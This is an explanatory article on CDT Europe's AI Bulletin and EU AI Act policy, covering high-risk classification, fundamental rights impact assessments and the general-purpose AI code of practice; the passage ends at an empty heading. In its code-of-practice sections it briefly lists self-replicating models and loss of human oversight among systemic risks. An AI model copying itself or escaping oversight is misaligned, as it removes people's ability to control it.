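# CDT Europe's AI Bulletin: a civil-society newsletter on the EU AI Act

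## The bulletin, its publisher and its readers

*CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* is a monthly email newsletter on artificial intelligence policy in the European Union. CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation whose other office is in Washington, DC. The bulletin was running by June 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and has since covered the law's entry into force and first round of amendments. CDT also posts editions publicly on its website. CDT Europe openly lobbies on the legislation that the bulletin covers. In the 2023 editions, it describes a negotiating position and then asks the negotiators to change it.

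### CDT and CDT Europe

CDT was founded in 1994, according to the American Packard Foundation's page *Center for Democracy and Technology*, which also lists a $1.2 million grant for general support in 2025. Much of CDT's early work concerned American internet law. According to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020), CDT helped draft what became Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. By its 25th anniversary, CDT had a team of 30 across the two offices. Alexandra Reeve Givens became its president and chief executive in the spring of 2020.

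That was also the Brussels office's first full year. CDT Europe's *Europe Office*, an older page on CDT's website, describes the office as an international non-profit under Belgian law with its own board, so it is legally more than a branch. Its early concerns were privacy and state surveillance. In a one-page overview, CDT Europe (2020) called for EU rules that protect encrypted communications and for stronger safeguards in the proposals to let police obtain electronic evidence across borders.

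CDT Europe now divides its work into three programmes. Online Expression & Civic Space covers platforms and content moderation. Security, Surveillance & Human Rights covers spyware, encryption and police access to data. The third, Equity & Data, is mainly responsible for AI. Under this programme, CDT Europe argues that developers and users of AI systems should assess and document the risks to human rights, and that people affected by automated decisions should have explanations and remedies.

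Iverna McGowan directed CDT Europe in 2023. Asha Allen, who led its advocacy on online expression at the time, was Secretary General by autumn 2025. On 16 October 2025 CDT Europe announced its first Advisory Council, chaired by Sophie in 't Veld. She sat in the European Parliament for 20 years, as IAPP's *Sophie in 't Veld* records, and was rapporteur (the member in charge of the report) for its inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. Other members introduced that autumn include a professor of information law in Amsterdam, a digital rights adviser at the European Network Against Racism and an investigative journalist at the German site netzpolitik.org. These members came to AI from surveillance, discrimination and platform law, and the bulletin favours similar subjects.

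The two offices differ most in their funding. CDT Europe does not accept donations from private companies. Its Europe Office page thanks the Open Society Foundations, Civitates, the European AI & Society Fund, Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation for their support in 2022. The page also gives the office's number (57305017757-64) in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. CDT in Washington accepts corporate donations. CDT's *Financials* puts its US income for 2024 at about $10.5 million, of which foundations gave 56% and corporations 24%, or about $2.5 million. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are listed in the band above $100,000, OpenAI in the band above $50,000 and Anthropic in the band above $10,000.

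Several of those donors build the general-purpose AI models that the AI Act regulates. Both offices state that funders have no influence over what CDT publishes, and the Brussels office's rule against company donations is stricter than the rules many advocacy groups set for themselves. But the rule covers only gifts made to CDT Europe, so money that companies give in Washington could still pay for work in Brussels. That possibility is relevant when the bulletin covers the duties of model developers.

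### The AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each settle their own version. Both must approve the same text for it to become law, so their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues, while officials work through the less disputed articles in technical meetings.

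The Commission published its AI Act proposal in April 2021. The Council fixed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and a first short trilogue followed on 14 June. The three institutions reached a deal in December 2023. In the June 2023 issue of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) complained that trilogues are "an opaque process with little room for civil society consultation". That opacity also made a newsletter useful, because outsiders could not attend the meetings and needed someone in Brussels to tell them how drafts and positions had changed.

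The law takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the danger of the use. It bans a few practices outright, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. The next category is high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists many of them by use, including hiring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. A company that puts such a system on the market (the provider) must manage its risks, document it and check that it complies with the law before sale. An organisation that uses the system in its own work (the deployer) has lighter duties, though some deployers must first write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers how the system may affect people's rights. Some other systems, such as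 chatbots and image generators, carry transparency duties. The Act places few obligations on everything else.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't fit this scheme well because the same model can draft a birthday poem or sort job applications. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter. All providers of these models must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 as one way to show compliance. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

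The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages, and an amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, pushed the high-risk stages back. In May of that year, CDT Europe (2026) reported the agreement between Parliament and Council in the bulletin, and by August the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) was briefing clients on the finished text. The main dates are now these:

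| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
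| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws |

The law's rules for the largest AI developers already apply, but most of the protections for people subject to high-risk systems, on which CDT Europe campaigned hardest in 2023, are still a year or more away. Preparations continue, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked in November 2026 for comments on a draft template for the impact assessment.

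### Editions and format

The bulletin's exact starting date is uncertain, but spring 2023 is a reasonable estimate, and it certainly existed by June 2023. On 19 May 2023, CDT invited readers of its general monthly newsletter, *EU AI Act Advances; SCOTUS Protects Free Speech Online* (2023), to sign up for "CDT's EU AI Policy Bulletin", which could have been already running or about to begin. The earliest edition that can be found is from June 2023. CDT calls it a "special edition", which hints at earlier ordinary ones but could equally mean only that the whole issue covers a single subject.

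The July issue is therefore not the first, although it reads somewhat like one, with definitions and a careful survey of the main disputes over the law. In that issue of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) announced that they would skip August and return in September. The August break seems to have remained a habit, since CDT Europe advertised the September 2025 issue as its "back-to-office" edition.

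Rachele Ceraulo and Vânia Reis of CDT Europe have bylines on both 2023 editions. The July edition has three numbered parts: the AI Act at length, "Other 'AI & EU' News", and recommended summer reading. Analysis of the Act fills most of the June edition. It covers the Council's position, then the Parliament's, compares them, and ends with what the final text still needed from a human rights perspective. There, CDT calls for a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities, among other things. The news items that follow range well beyond the Act, and include a French constitutional court decision letting algorithms analyse surveillance video around the 2024 Olympics. Another item covers an American proposal to confine the Council of Europe's AI treaty to public bodies, which the authors thought would "significantly water down" the agreement.

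Later editions are known mostly from CDT Europe's own short announcements, which name the subjects but don't show how the bulletin treated them. For the April 2025 edition, CDT Europe (2025) listed the end of the proposed AI Liability Directive, the Commission's AI Continent plan, forthcoming guidelines on general-purpose models and privacy regulators' attention to Grok and Meta. In September the subjects included simplification and the Act's implementation, and in October two new EU strategies for AI in industry and science. The latest edition of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* that can be traced is from June 2026, by Aimée Duprat-Macabies. In its opening lines, which appeared in CDT's news feed, Duprat-Macabies (2026) reported that after months of delay the Commission had announced the membership of oversight bodies and finished its guidance on transparency. By then the bulletin had moved from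 covering how the law was made to covering its implementation.

CDT Europe has a second monthly newsletter, the *EU Tech Policy Brief*, which is easy to confuse with the AI Bulletin. Ceraulo and Reis wrote for both in 2023, and both have continued since. CDT's *Latest Insights* lists a Brief for 15 November 2023 and an AI Bulletin for 27 November, and CDT Europe's home page showed December 2025 issues of each. The Brief covers all of the office's work. Its September 2023 issue (Reis and Ceraulo, 2023) had one item on facial recognition under the AI Act, one on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and one on exports of surveillance technology, followed by a "press corner" of quotations that staff had given to newspapers. It ended by pointing readers to the AI newsletter. The Brief is the better source on CDT Europe's own activities, while the bulletin is more useful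 for following EU AI policy.

The CDT Europe bulletin competes with two other newsletters, both of which appear about twice as often. The *EU AI Act Newsletter* is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its concern with extreme risks from advanced AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes it as brief and biweekly. Its format is tighter than the bulletin's, with short "Developments" followed by "Analyses" that mostly summarise articles and open letters by other people. The November 2026 issue includes the impact-assessment template, but also the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and a letter demanding full enforcement of the rules for frontier models. *EDRi-gram* is published fortnightly by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and AI is only one of its subjects. In the issue of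 17 May 2023, EDRi (2023) promoted an Irish petition against police facial recognition, a video on free software and a discussion of the EU's proposed rules on child sexual abuse material. The CDT Europe bulletin differs from the first newsletter in its rights perspective and from the second in its concentration on AI.

### Who reads it

Ceraulo and Reis open both 2023 editions with the remark that "Policymakers in Europe are hard at work on all things artificial intelligence", and promise to keep "you" updated, which suggests that the reader is not one of those policymakers. The June edition also explains "conformity assessment" and "regulatory sandboxes", terms that anyone negotiating the Act would already have known. The natural audience is an informed outsider, such as a campaigner at another organisation, a journalist, a researcher or perhaps a company lawyer. But policymakers are an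 obvious second audience for some passages, since urging the Council to adopt a ban makes little sense unless one hopes that somebody there will read it.

No public subscriber figure or reader survey exists for the bulletin, so it is hard to establish who reads it. CDT Europe does have regular contact with officials. In the same May 2023 email that advertised the bulletin, CDT told readers that its Brussels staff were meeting member states about the Act. The office also runs a series of roundtables with the Open Government Partnership, an international body that brings governments and civil society together. A TU Delft event entry for the fifth roundtable, on the Digital Services Act, gives the aim as "a standing space" where officials can exchange views with expert civil society.

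The seventh roundtable, on 22 September 2025, dealt with the AI Act's implementation. CDT Europe counted around 50 participants from civil society, the EU institutions, member states and regulatory authorities. FRA, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, took part and published a short notice that confirms this mix and adds standardisation organisations to the list. On 24 September, CDT Europe and 30 other organisations sent the Commission and member states a letter asking them to keep the Act on schedule. The September bulletin came out on 26 September, and its announced subjects included the Act's implementation. Since officials had discussed the same subject at the roundtable that week, at least some of them probably subscribed to the bulletin.

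CDT Europe's standing has, if anything, risen since. On 16 November 2026 the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, through which outside groups advise on the law's application, elected the office's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views. But all of this is evidence about the organisation, and officials can attend a roundtable or serve with Lázaro Cabrera on the Forum without reading the newsletter. Readership among policymakers is plausible but unmeasured.

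## Rights-based regulation and the July 2023 edition

The July 2023 edition of the bulletin came out as negotiators were reaching the hard parts of the AI Act. Ceraulo and Reis reported that the EU institutions had announced as many as 13 technical meetings for the summer, and officials already expected quick agreement on matters such as how providers check high-risk systems before sale. Most of the edition covers four unresolved disputes between Parliament and Council over what counts as an AI system, how to decide that a system is high-risk, which uses belong on the high-risk list, and whether deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

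Nearly all of this is reporting. CDT Europe gives its own opinion on only two of the disputes, the definition and the rights assessment, and labels it as such ("In our view", "CDT Europe has consistently cautioned"). It describes both positions on the high-risk test and the high-risk list without taking a side, which is a little surprising because those two decisions settle who gets most of the law's protection. The other clear advocacy is in the news items, where CDT Europe advises caution about a voluntary EU–US code of conduct on AI because some countries might never pass binding rules afterward.

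### The definition of an AI system

The Act does not apply to software outside its definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI through a list of programming techniques in an annex, which the Commission could update. Parliament and the Council both moved the definition into the Act's articles but disagreed about its breadth. Parliament based its definition on the OECD's, which covers machine-based systems with varying degrees of autonomy. The Council wanted to cover only systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods to infer outputs from inputs.

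Ceraulo and Reis reported that several governments thought Parliament's definition of AI was too broad, and that support was growing for waiting until the OECD had revised its own. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* describes the options in much the same way, which supports their reporting.

The opinion that follows is thinner. CDT Europe considered both definitions vague enough to create "dangerous loopholes", and was preparing a paper with a better one. But the authors don't name a single system that would slip through, so a reader has to take the objection on trust. (They also attribute one definition to the "European Council", which is a different institution, made up of national leaders.)

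Article 3(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) combines the two positions. It keeps Parliament's broad outline, without a list of techniques, but adds that the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Recital 12, in the explanatory text before the articles, excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. From a rights perspective, this is a gap. If officials write a points formula that wrongly denies people benefits, those people lose as much as they would from a machine-learning model, but the AI Act probably won't help them. They would have to rely on data protection, equality or administrative law.

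### The test for high-risk systems

In the Commission's draft, every system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Both Parliament and Council added a second condition, which ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* calls an "extra layer". Under the Council's version, a listed system would be high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory", meaning it played no significant part in the human's decision.

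Parliament's condition was that a system pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which providers would judge for themselves. A provider that saw no such risk would have to notify the national authority. Under the amendments that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal, the authority would then have three months to object, and a provider that misclassified its system and sold it before that deadline would face a fine.

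Most governments defended the Council's text. Ceraulo and Reis added that some were willing to work from Parliament's version if negotiators dropped the notification or set mandatory criteria for the self-assessment. This remark turned out to be the best guide to the final law, which does both.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system fits at least one of four descriptions:

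- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A provider that classifies its system as not high-risk must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it no longer has to wait for an authority's reply. Authorities can ask for the reasoning later. The 2026 amendments kept the documentation and registration duties and shortened the registration form. This process is quicker for companies than Parliament's procedure, but a mistaken or self-serving classification can go unnoticed until someone checks it.

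### The list in Annex III

The Council removed crime analytics, police detection of deepfakes, and travel document checks from the Commission's list. It added critical digital infrastructure, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Parliament's additions included border surveillance, migration forecasting, systems meant to influence voters, and the recommender systems of the largest online platforms.

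Ceraulo and Reis describe Parliament's version of the high-risk list as an expansion, which is right overall but omits an important deletion. Parliament also removed police systems that predict whether a person will offend, because it wanted to ban them altogether. A shorter high-risk list can therefore mean stricter law, and the edition would have been clearer if it had explained this.

The final Annex III kept all five of the Council's changes. Of Parliament's four additions, the Act includes systems for influencing elections and for identifying people in migration and border control, but omits migration forecasting and platform recommender systems. The Act bans crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits and classifies much of the remaining crime prediction as high-risk.

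### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Of the disputes covered, CDT Europe had the firmest view on impact assessments. It had long warned about the limits of a risk-based approach and wanted a rights-based one, and it expected the assessments to make public and private bodies more accountable. According to the bulletin, Parliament wanted deployers to carry out an assessment before using a high-risk system, and to give equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to comment. The Council's position contained no such duty, though officials had hinted in technical meetings that it might accept one. Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* supports this with a document of 10 July in which the Presidency asked governments whether they could be flexible on this point.

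CDT Europe's AI Bulletin mixes argument into its reporting when it attributes the Council's apparent softening to the Act's "original intended purpose", which it describes as protecting individual rights from AI. The first recital of the Commission's original text gave the purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market" and listed fundamental rights among the public interests that the law would also pursue. The original text therefore did not put rights first, though CDT Europe could fairly argue that they should come first.

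The summary of Parliament's proposal also omits its strongest provision. Under the proposed Article 29a, a deployer that could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks would have had to inform the authority and not use the system, which would have made the assessment a condition of use. The summary also overstates the scope of the duty, since Parliament exempted critical infrastructure and excused small and medium-sized firms from the consultation.

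The final duty is much narrower. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would have needed an assessment under Parliament's text but does not need one under Article 27, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. The bulletin had hoped for accountability "in private and public sectors alike", but the duty now falls mainly on the public sector.

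### An example: ranking benefit claims

Suppose a city welfare office buys a machine-learning system to rank housing benefit claims by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. Staff investigate the highest-ranked claims and pay the rest quickly. The developer trained the system on past investigations, which concentrated on recent migrants, so it ranks new claims from migrants as more suspicious. A person still makes every final decision, but claimants under investigation wait months for their rent money.

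Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The provider might reply that the ranking only prepares a human decision. That reply fails under the final Act, because the system profiles individual claimants. Under Parliament's text the provider could have claimed that there was no significant risk, but it would have had to put the claim to the authority. Assuming that the system counts as high-risk, the office's duties compare as follows:

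| | Parliament's proposal, 2023 | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Purpose, place and period of use; groups affected; compliance with rights law; likely effects on rights and the environment; risks to vulnerable groups; a plan to reduce harm; oversight and redress | How, when and how often the office will use the system; groups affected; specific risks to them; human oversight; measures if the harm occurs, including complaints |
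| Consultation | Representatives of affected groups, as far as possible, with six weeks to reply | No duty to consult |
| No workable plan to reduce the harm | The office must not use the system | No express rule |
| Disclosure | Notice to the authority and a public summary | Completed template to the authority and, under the Act's registration rules, a public summary |

The practical difference is in the middle two rows. Under Parliament's text, an equality body could have asked for error rates by nationality before the system went live. The office might then have investigated some claims at random to compare the ranking with an unbiased sample. If there was no credible way to reduce the harm, the office would have had to abandon the system.

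Under Article 27 the office must still identify migrants as an affected group and describe the risk to them, which creates a record that a regulator or court can use later. But it can do this without speaking to any migrants' organisation, then submit the form and start using the system. Authorities have separate powers to act against dangerous systems, and discrimination law applies throughout, though both are more likely to help after claimants have lost money.

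The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a public authority until 2 August 2030 to comply if its system was on the market before the duty begins in December 2027 and has not changed significantly in design.

### The case for starting from rights

Ceraulo and Reis name the rights-based approach without setting out the reasoning for it. A reasonable reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion.

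The first premise is that harm to rights depends on context. A program that ranks applications does far more damage when a welfare office uses it to decide who waits for rent money than when a museum uses it to hand out free tickets. EU lawmakers acknowledge in Recital 93 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside Article 27, that risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design.

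Risk categories fixed in advance will miss some harmful contexts. When the European Parliament and Council explained why more organisations should be able to process sensitive data to correct bias, they gave an example from outside the high-risk category: biased tools for assessing applications for public permits and licences, which can restrict people's rights. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but it has to find a risk comparable to those already there, and by then people may have been harmed for years.

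The conclusion is that deployers should assess the effects on rights before they use a system, since they know the context better than the provider does. This is sensible, but it doesn't fix the problem in the second premise. The rights assessment CDT Europe supported in July 2023 was part of a risk-based law and applied only to systems already in the high-risk category, so an office that uses a biased permit tool would not have to write one. Parliament's proposal and the final law both had this limit. Even Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), backed by a civil society coalition, called for all deployers to publish an assessment before each deployment only for high-risk systems. A fully rights-based law would need at least a short check for uses outside the high-risk list, perhaps by every public body.

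An assessment is also not enough, because a deployer can carefully document a use that nobody should permit. CDT Europe therefore sought to combine assessments with bans and remedies. In their September 2023 brief, Reis and Ceraulo called for a ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance, and for case-by-case permission, oversight and redress for other uses of biometric data. The coalition statement, as reported in EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, likewise paired the assessment with a public database and a right to complain. Without such measures, the approach depends heavily on the honesty of the organisation that wants to use the system.

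### Objections

Defenders of fixed categories appeal to legal certainty, which SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes as an aim of the whole proposal. A company that can find its product on a list knows its duties before it invests, whereas two honest assessors may disagree about whether a system threatens dignity or equal treatment. This is a good argument against making a system's legal category depend on an open-ended rights analysis, but a weaker one against Article 27, where the category is already settled. Industry has also been willing to accept case-by-case judgement when it narrows the law. BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, praised the Council's approach to classification, which took into account how much an output mattered to each decision.

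Cost is a more serious worry for small firms. The German AI Association, whose position The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised during the negotiations, warned of disproportionate compliance costs. It wanted the high-risk list limited to critical areas and the classification to consider a company's size and resources. But wrongly losing a benefit harms a claimant just as much when the software comes from a start-up. It makes more sense to help small firms with templates and lighter procedures than to treat their systems as less dangerous. Article 27 does not cover most private deployers, so the cost argument now applies mainly to the provider's duties.

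The AI Act's assessment overlaps with data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must already write a data protection impact assessment if their processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk. That assessment also considers people's rights and freedoms, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* suggests that it inspired the AI Act's version. Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* asked whether the additional assessment would be among deployers' heaviest responsibilities. The welfare office would describe much the same system and many of the same risks twice. Combining the documents would reduce this duplication, but the combined version should keep the questions that data protection staff might neglect, such as whether the ranking delays payments to one group more than another. Parliament proposed in 2023 that deployers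 do the two assessments together, and since the 2026 amendments they may copy or cross-refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

The broadest objection is that the Act is already too demanding. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) dismissed the later amendments as mostly cosmetic. If so, adding more rights analysis would make the problem worse. The objection is most convincing against the long list of duties on providers and much less so against the rights assessment, which covers a minority of deployers, needs no regulator's approval and can reuse existing work. A critic could consistently want fewer duties for providers and a stronger Article 27. The assessment duty does not apply yet, so its practical burden is still a guess.

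## Systemic risk and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The rights assessment in Article 27 applies to organisations that use AI systems. Companies that build general-purpose models have separate duties, and the code of practice describes in detail how they can meet them. In 2025 CDT Europe argued that the drafters of the code had sidelined risks to fundamental rights that the AI Act names.

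How the bulletin covered this dispute is unknown. The closest subject in CDT Europe's announcements, in April 2025, is the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which are separate from the code. CDT Europe's arguments about the code come from papers it published outside the bulletin.

### The code and its drafters

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice, which must take international approaches into account. The EU AI Act also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, and the AI Office to invite every provider of a general-purpose model to sign. (A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content.)

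Independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them, and they include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders were involved, including model developers, academics, member states and civil society organisations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They mainly commented on drafts, which the chairs then revised. According to the chairs' introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July.

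The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter applies to most general-purpose models and includes a standard form on which providers record information such as a model's technical details, uses and training data. The copyright chapter covers how companies collect that data. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers must ensure their web crawlers follow machine-readable instructions from site owners, and must make reasonable efforts to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers. The safety and security chapter, by far the most contested on fundamental rights, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

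Signing the code is voluntary. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) lists less administrative work and more legal certainty as benefits of signing, but notes that signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act. The final text of the code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), likewise warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

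### The legal meaning of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

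The systemic-risk rules cover models with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a covered model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

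A harm from a model above the threshold is systemic only if it meets the definition. The threshold is also fixed, while which models are "the most advanced" keeps changing. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

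The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* adds examples of systemic risk, starting with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then lists dangers that international approaches have identified, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they create no duties and cannot override its articles.

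### What changed in the third draft

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to treat five risks as systemic: cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". It listed privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse imagery as "additional" risks, which signatories promised to consider when looking for other systemic risks.

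The third draft, published in March 2025, kept four of the five risks on the required list and moved discrimination to the second list, which now covered risks "for potential consideration". Discrimination had been the only fundamental rights risk with its own entry on the required list; privacy had never had one. Critics often described the change, less precisely, as the removal of fundamental rights from that list.

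Under the third draft, signatories still had to assess any other systemic risk, even an "optional" one, if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The provider would make that judgement itself. Each risk on the required list needed measurable tiers, including one at which the provider would consider the risk unacceptable, but a company could avoid setting such a limit for discrimination.

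### CDT Europe's argument

CDT Europe responded on 18 March 2025 with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It began with the drafters' apparent reading of Article 3(65), under which a harm is systemic only if it results directly from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. This reading excludes harms that older models also cause, even if the newest models cause far more of them.

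CDT Europe thought this reading contradicted the rest of the Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy, and links systemic risk to a model's reach. The serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Commission may replace technical standards that neglect those rights, so CDT Europe found it "perplexing" that a code could neglect them without the same consequence. It concluded that the drafters should have considered how widely the largest models could spread a harm, whether or not the harm was new.

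This is a good policy argument, but the legal text gives it less support. The article itself defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. It mentions reach only as one reason a risk may have a significant impact, so wide use alone does not obviously satisfy the definition. The examples in Recital 110 show that lawmakers thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, but not that it always is.

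CDT Europe also made a better argument, that discrimination passes the drafters' own test. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability. Smaller models are prejudiced too, but the risk still counts as "specific" to advanced models by the standard the drafters applied elsewhere. They kept manipulation and cyberattacks on the required list because advanced models could make them much worse, even though smaller models can also help with both. They should have applied the same standard to discrimination.

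The strongest legal objection to the narrow reading is probably that it would leave the Commission little reason to designate models because of their impact. If only risks from frontier capabilities count, a company whose model qualifies through its reach might have little to assess. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. From its maker's statements, R1 appeared to fall below the computing threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it, partly because of its number of users.

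### The drafters' reply

In the third draft, the drafters explained that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws could better address risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, without denying that these risks were serious. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, they reasoned that downstream providers, the companies that build products on a general-purpose model, should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights because the model has a wide range of uses beyond its developer's direct knowledge.

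CDT Europe replied that the other laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers" such as the largest app stores, requires no such assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation can apply to AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. And many products built on general-purpose models are outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the Act's main duties for downstream providers don't apply to them.

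Some harms also begin before any downstream company is involved. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors pointed to child sexual abuse material in training datasets. The developer can search its data and remove the images, but a company that rents access to the finished model usually cannot see the data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, saying that regulators hold engines to safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle built around them. The comparison is useful but slightly wrong, because EU rules require approval of whole vehicle types as well as many of their parts. With that correction, it supports duties for both the models and the products built on them, since a car with a good engine can still have bad brakes, and a carmaker cannot fix a defect inside a sealed engine.

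### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by their written answers. The tool sends each answer to another company's general-purpose model for a score. The model gives lower scores to people who write in a minority dialect, even when their answers are equally good.

The drafters are right that the software company can see this problem better than the model's developer. The company knows that the scores affect hiring, while the developer may not know that the tool exists. The company can write the same answer in two dialects and compare the scores. It can also have the model extract qualifications without scoring the prose, or switch models. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company will have to manage risks to fundamental rights.

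CDT Europe doubted that this duty would help. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal only with risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information. CDT Europe argued that the rule would therefore not cover bias inside the model. That overstates the gap, because the changes just described are all design choices. But those changes may not remove the bias entirely, and the software company cannot retrain someone else's model. CDT Europe also complained that the third draft did not require developers to tell downstream providers what they had done to detect bias in their training data, which would make the bias harder to find.

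The case for involving the developer is much stronger if ten competing tools use the same model. An applicant may then be rejected by many employers for the same reason. Each software company would have to discover the fault separately, whereas the developer could test for it once and correct it for everyone. The second draft's entry on discrimination had covered almost exactly this situation, mentioning models that transfer illegal patterns "to many downstream systems".

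A further weakness in the drafters' reply is that their division of labour now leaves a gap of more than two years. Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the rules for high-risk recruitment tools were postponed to December 2027. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on equality and data protection law. The drafters could not have known about the postponement in March 2025.

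Each company should have a duty that matches what it can control. The developer should test for common forms of discrimination and share the results, and the software company should test the finished tool on realistic applications. The developer can test whether a model marks down a dialect without predicting every hiring product, which would be unreasonable to expect.

### The letters to the Commission

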